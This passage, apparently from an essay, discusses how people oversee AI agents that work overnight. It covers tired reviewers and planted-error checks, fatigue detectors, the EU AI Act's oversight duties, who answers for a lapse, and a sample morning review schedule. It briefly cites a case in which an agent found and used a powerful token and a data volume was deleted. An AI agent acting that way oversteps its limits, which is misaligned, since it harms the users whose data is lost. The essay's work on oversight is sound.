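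Another option is to pause a reviewer's approvals when she misses a planted error. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But one miss is weak evidence that she is tired. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors when alert and 40% when tired, and is tired in one session out of five. After a miss, the chance that she is tired rises from 20% to only 43%. Planting more errors would make it easier to tell whether she is tired, but would also use up her attention.

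A miss is therefore enough reason for a colleague to take over the rest of the session, since an unnecessary handover does little harm, but a miss is too little evidence for judging the reviewer's performance. Nobody appears to have tested whether giving reviewers such breaks improves the review of agents' work.

### Detecting fatigue and tightening permissions

Software could also try to detect that a user is tired and then limit what she can approve. It can use a camera to look for yawns, drooping eyelids and nodding. Logs can show whether she spends less time on each review while approving as much as before, disagrees with the agent less often, or stops asking for information when the stakes rise.

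Each signal has possible causes other than tiredness. For example, a user may disagree less because the agent has improved. Signals of tiredness can also miss task avoidance. A camera that detects sleepiness will miss the alert manager who is avoiding her mailbox. Mitchell and colleagues propose several of these log signals but give no error rates for detecting fatigue in people who oversee agents.

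Even a fairly accurate tiredness detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose users are too tired to review in 10 of 100 sessions, and the detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It will raise 17 alarms, 9 of them false, and miss 2 of the sessions with tired users.

When an alarm signals that a user is tired, sending her more prompts would add to the work she is already doing badly. A better response would be to let reversible work continue and hold payments, deletions and outgoing messages until morning. But a team that can tolerate this delay whenever an alarm sounds can probably tolerate it every night, and then it doesn't need a detector.

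That would also avoid the surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could use such data to judge performance, and that people may change their behaviour to score well, for instance by leaving each prompt open for ten seconds before approving it. A camera also records things other than tiredness, such as who else is in the room. If a team does use detection, the alarm should go only to the reviewer, who can then hand over the work without giving a reason.

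### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that tidies a developer's code normally would not.

*Article 14*, in the current text on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Only remote biometric identification needs separate confirmation by two people, with some exceptions for policing and border control. *Article 26*, on the same website, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight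 to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

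A company that employs someone who approves everything may not comply with Article 14. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that the article requires a person who is able to override the system, not just someone who is present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) concludes that rubber-stamping provides no meaningful oversight. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a company could meet the letter of the article by sending every action to a person, but adds that this would defeat its purpose.

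The wording supports the stricter reading, at least when an approver lacks the training to interpret the output or the authority to refuse it. The case is harder when the approver is capable but too tired to look. Article 14 concerns what the system enables people to do, so one lapse wouldn't prove that the provider had broken it. But an employer who gives one person hundreds of approvals a night would struggle to argue that the person had the "necessary support". Courts can't settle the question until the duties apply.

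The article also suits agents poorly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the article assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse its actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can also comply by setting an agent's rules beforehand, specifying when it must stop and ask, and inspecting the record of its actions afterwards. If this is right, the law would allow an agent to work overnight without a person approving each step.

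### Who should answer for a lapse

If an exhausted employee approves an agent's payment to a fraudster at 11 p.m., her employer can say checking was her job, and the vendor can say it warned users to check.

Mitchell and colleagues object that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the tools to do it well. The legal scholar Fink, cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), warns that the overseer could become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they could not realistically prevent. The EDPS (2025) likewise says that organisations shouldn't add a person to the decision process in order to deflect accountability for the system.

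Baum and colleagues argue that a person who deploys an agent owes an explanation for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. She also deserves blame if she set the rules carelessly or skipped the inspection without an excuse. If she did her part and the product failed to follow her rules, the provider must answer for the harm. She and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

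In the PocketOS case, Crane would owe the rental firms an explanation for the powerful token his agent found, and Railway would owe them one for deleting the volume immediately. Neither explanation would excuse the other party. But Baum and colleagues leave aside cases where the principal is an institution, and they don't say who should pay. So their account doesn't settle how to divide a loss between an employee and her employer.

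The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make some claims against vendors easier. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, courts can presume both, and the maker can then try to rebut the presumption. The directive covers harm to individuals, so it wouldn't help a company recover the value of its lost business data.

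After a reviewer wrongly approves a payment, it helps to ask whether a rested expert would have caught the problem from what the screen showed. If not, the vendor should answer for the design. If so, but the employer had scheduled a 14-hour day or allowed five seconds per request, the employer should answer. The reviewer deserves blame mainly when she had the time, the information and a way to hand the work over, and still chose not to look. Blaming reviewers for more than that would discourage them from admitting that they are tired.

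### A review schedule for a small team

Suppose four people run agents on weeknights. They can review for 90 minutes each morning, and each agent's work takes about 30 minutes to check, so they should start no more than three agents a night. The times and limits below are starting points that the team can adjust as it learns how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

| When | Who | What happens |
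|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | Requester | Writes down the task, the agent's limits and the expected result. A colleague reads the limits before the agent starts. |
| 6 p.m. | Software | Moves the agents to copies of the files and stops accepting approvals. Payments, permanent deletions and outgoing messages go into a queue. |
| Overnight | Person on call | Can stop an agent or tighten a rule, but not loosen one. |
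| Emergency | Person on call and a colleague | Each decides separately whether to allow the action. The permission covers that action only and expires after the repair. |
| 9:30 a.m. | First reviewer, who did not request the work | Notes what should have changed, then examines what did. Works for two periods of 45 minutes with a 10-minute break between them. |
| 10 a.m. | Second reviewer | Judges the queued actions without seeing the first reviewer's answers. |
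| 11:30 a.m. | Requester | Answers questions and releases what both reviewers approved. Anything disputed or unread stays in the queue. |
| Friday | Whole team | Discusses missed errors and rules that blocked useful work, then swaps roles for the next week. |

Anyone who was woken in the night skips the morning review. If a reviewer misses a planted error or feels too tired to continue, a colleague takes over the rest of the queue.

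The schedule can delay a payment or message by most of a day. A team whose customers need action at 3 a.m. should instead put someone on a night shift, with time to sleep beforehand and a colleague to take over in the morning.
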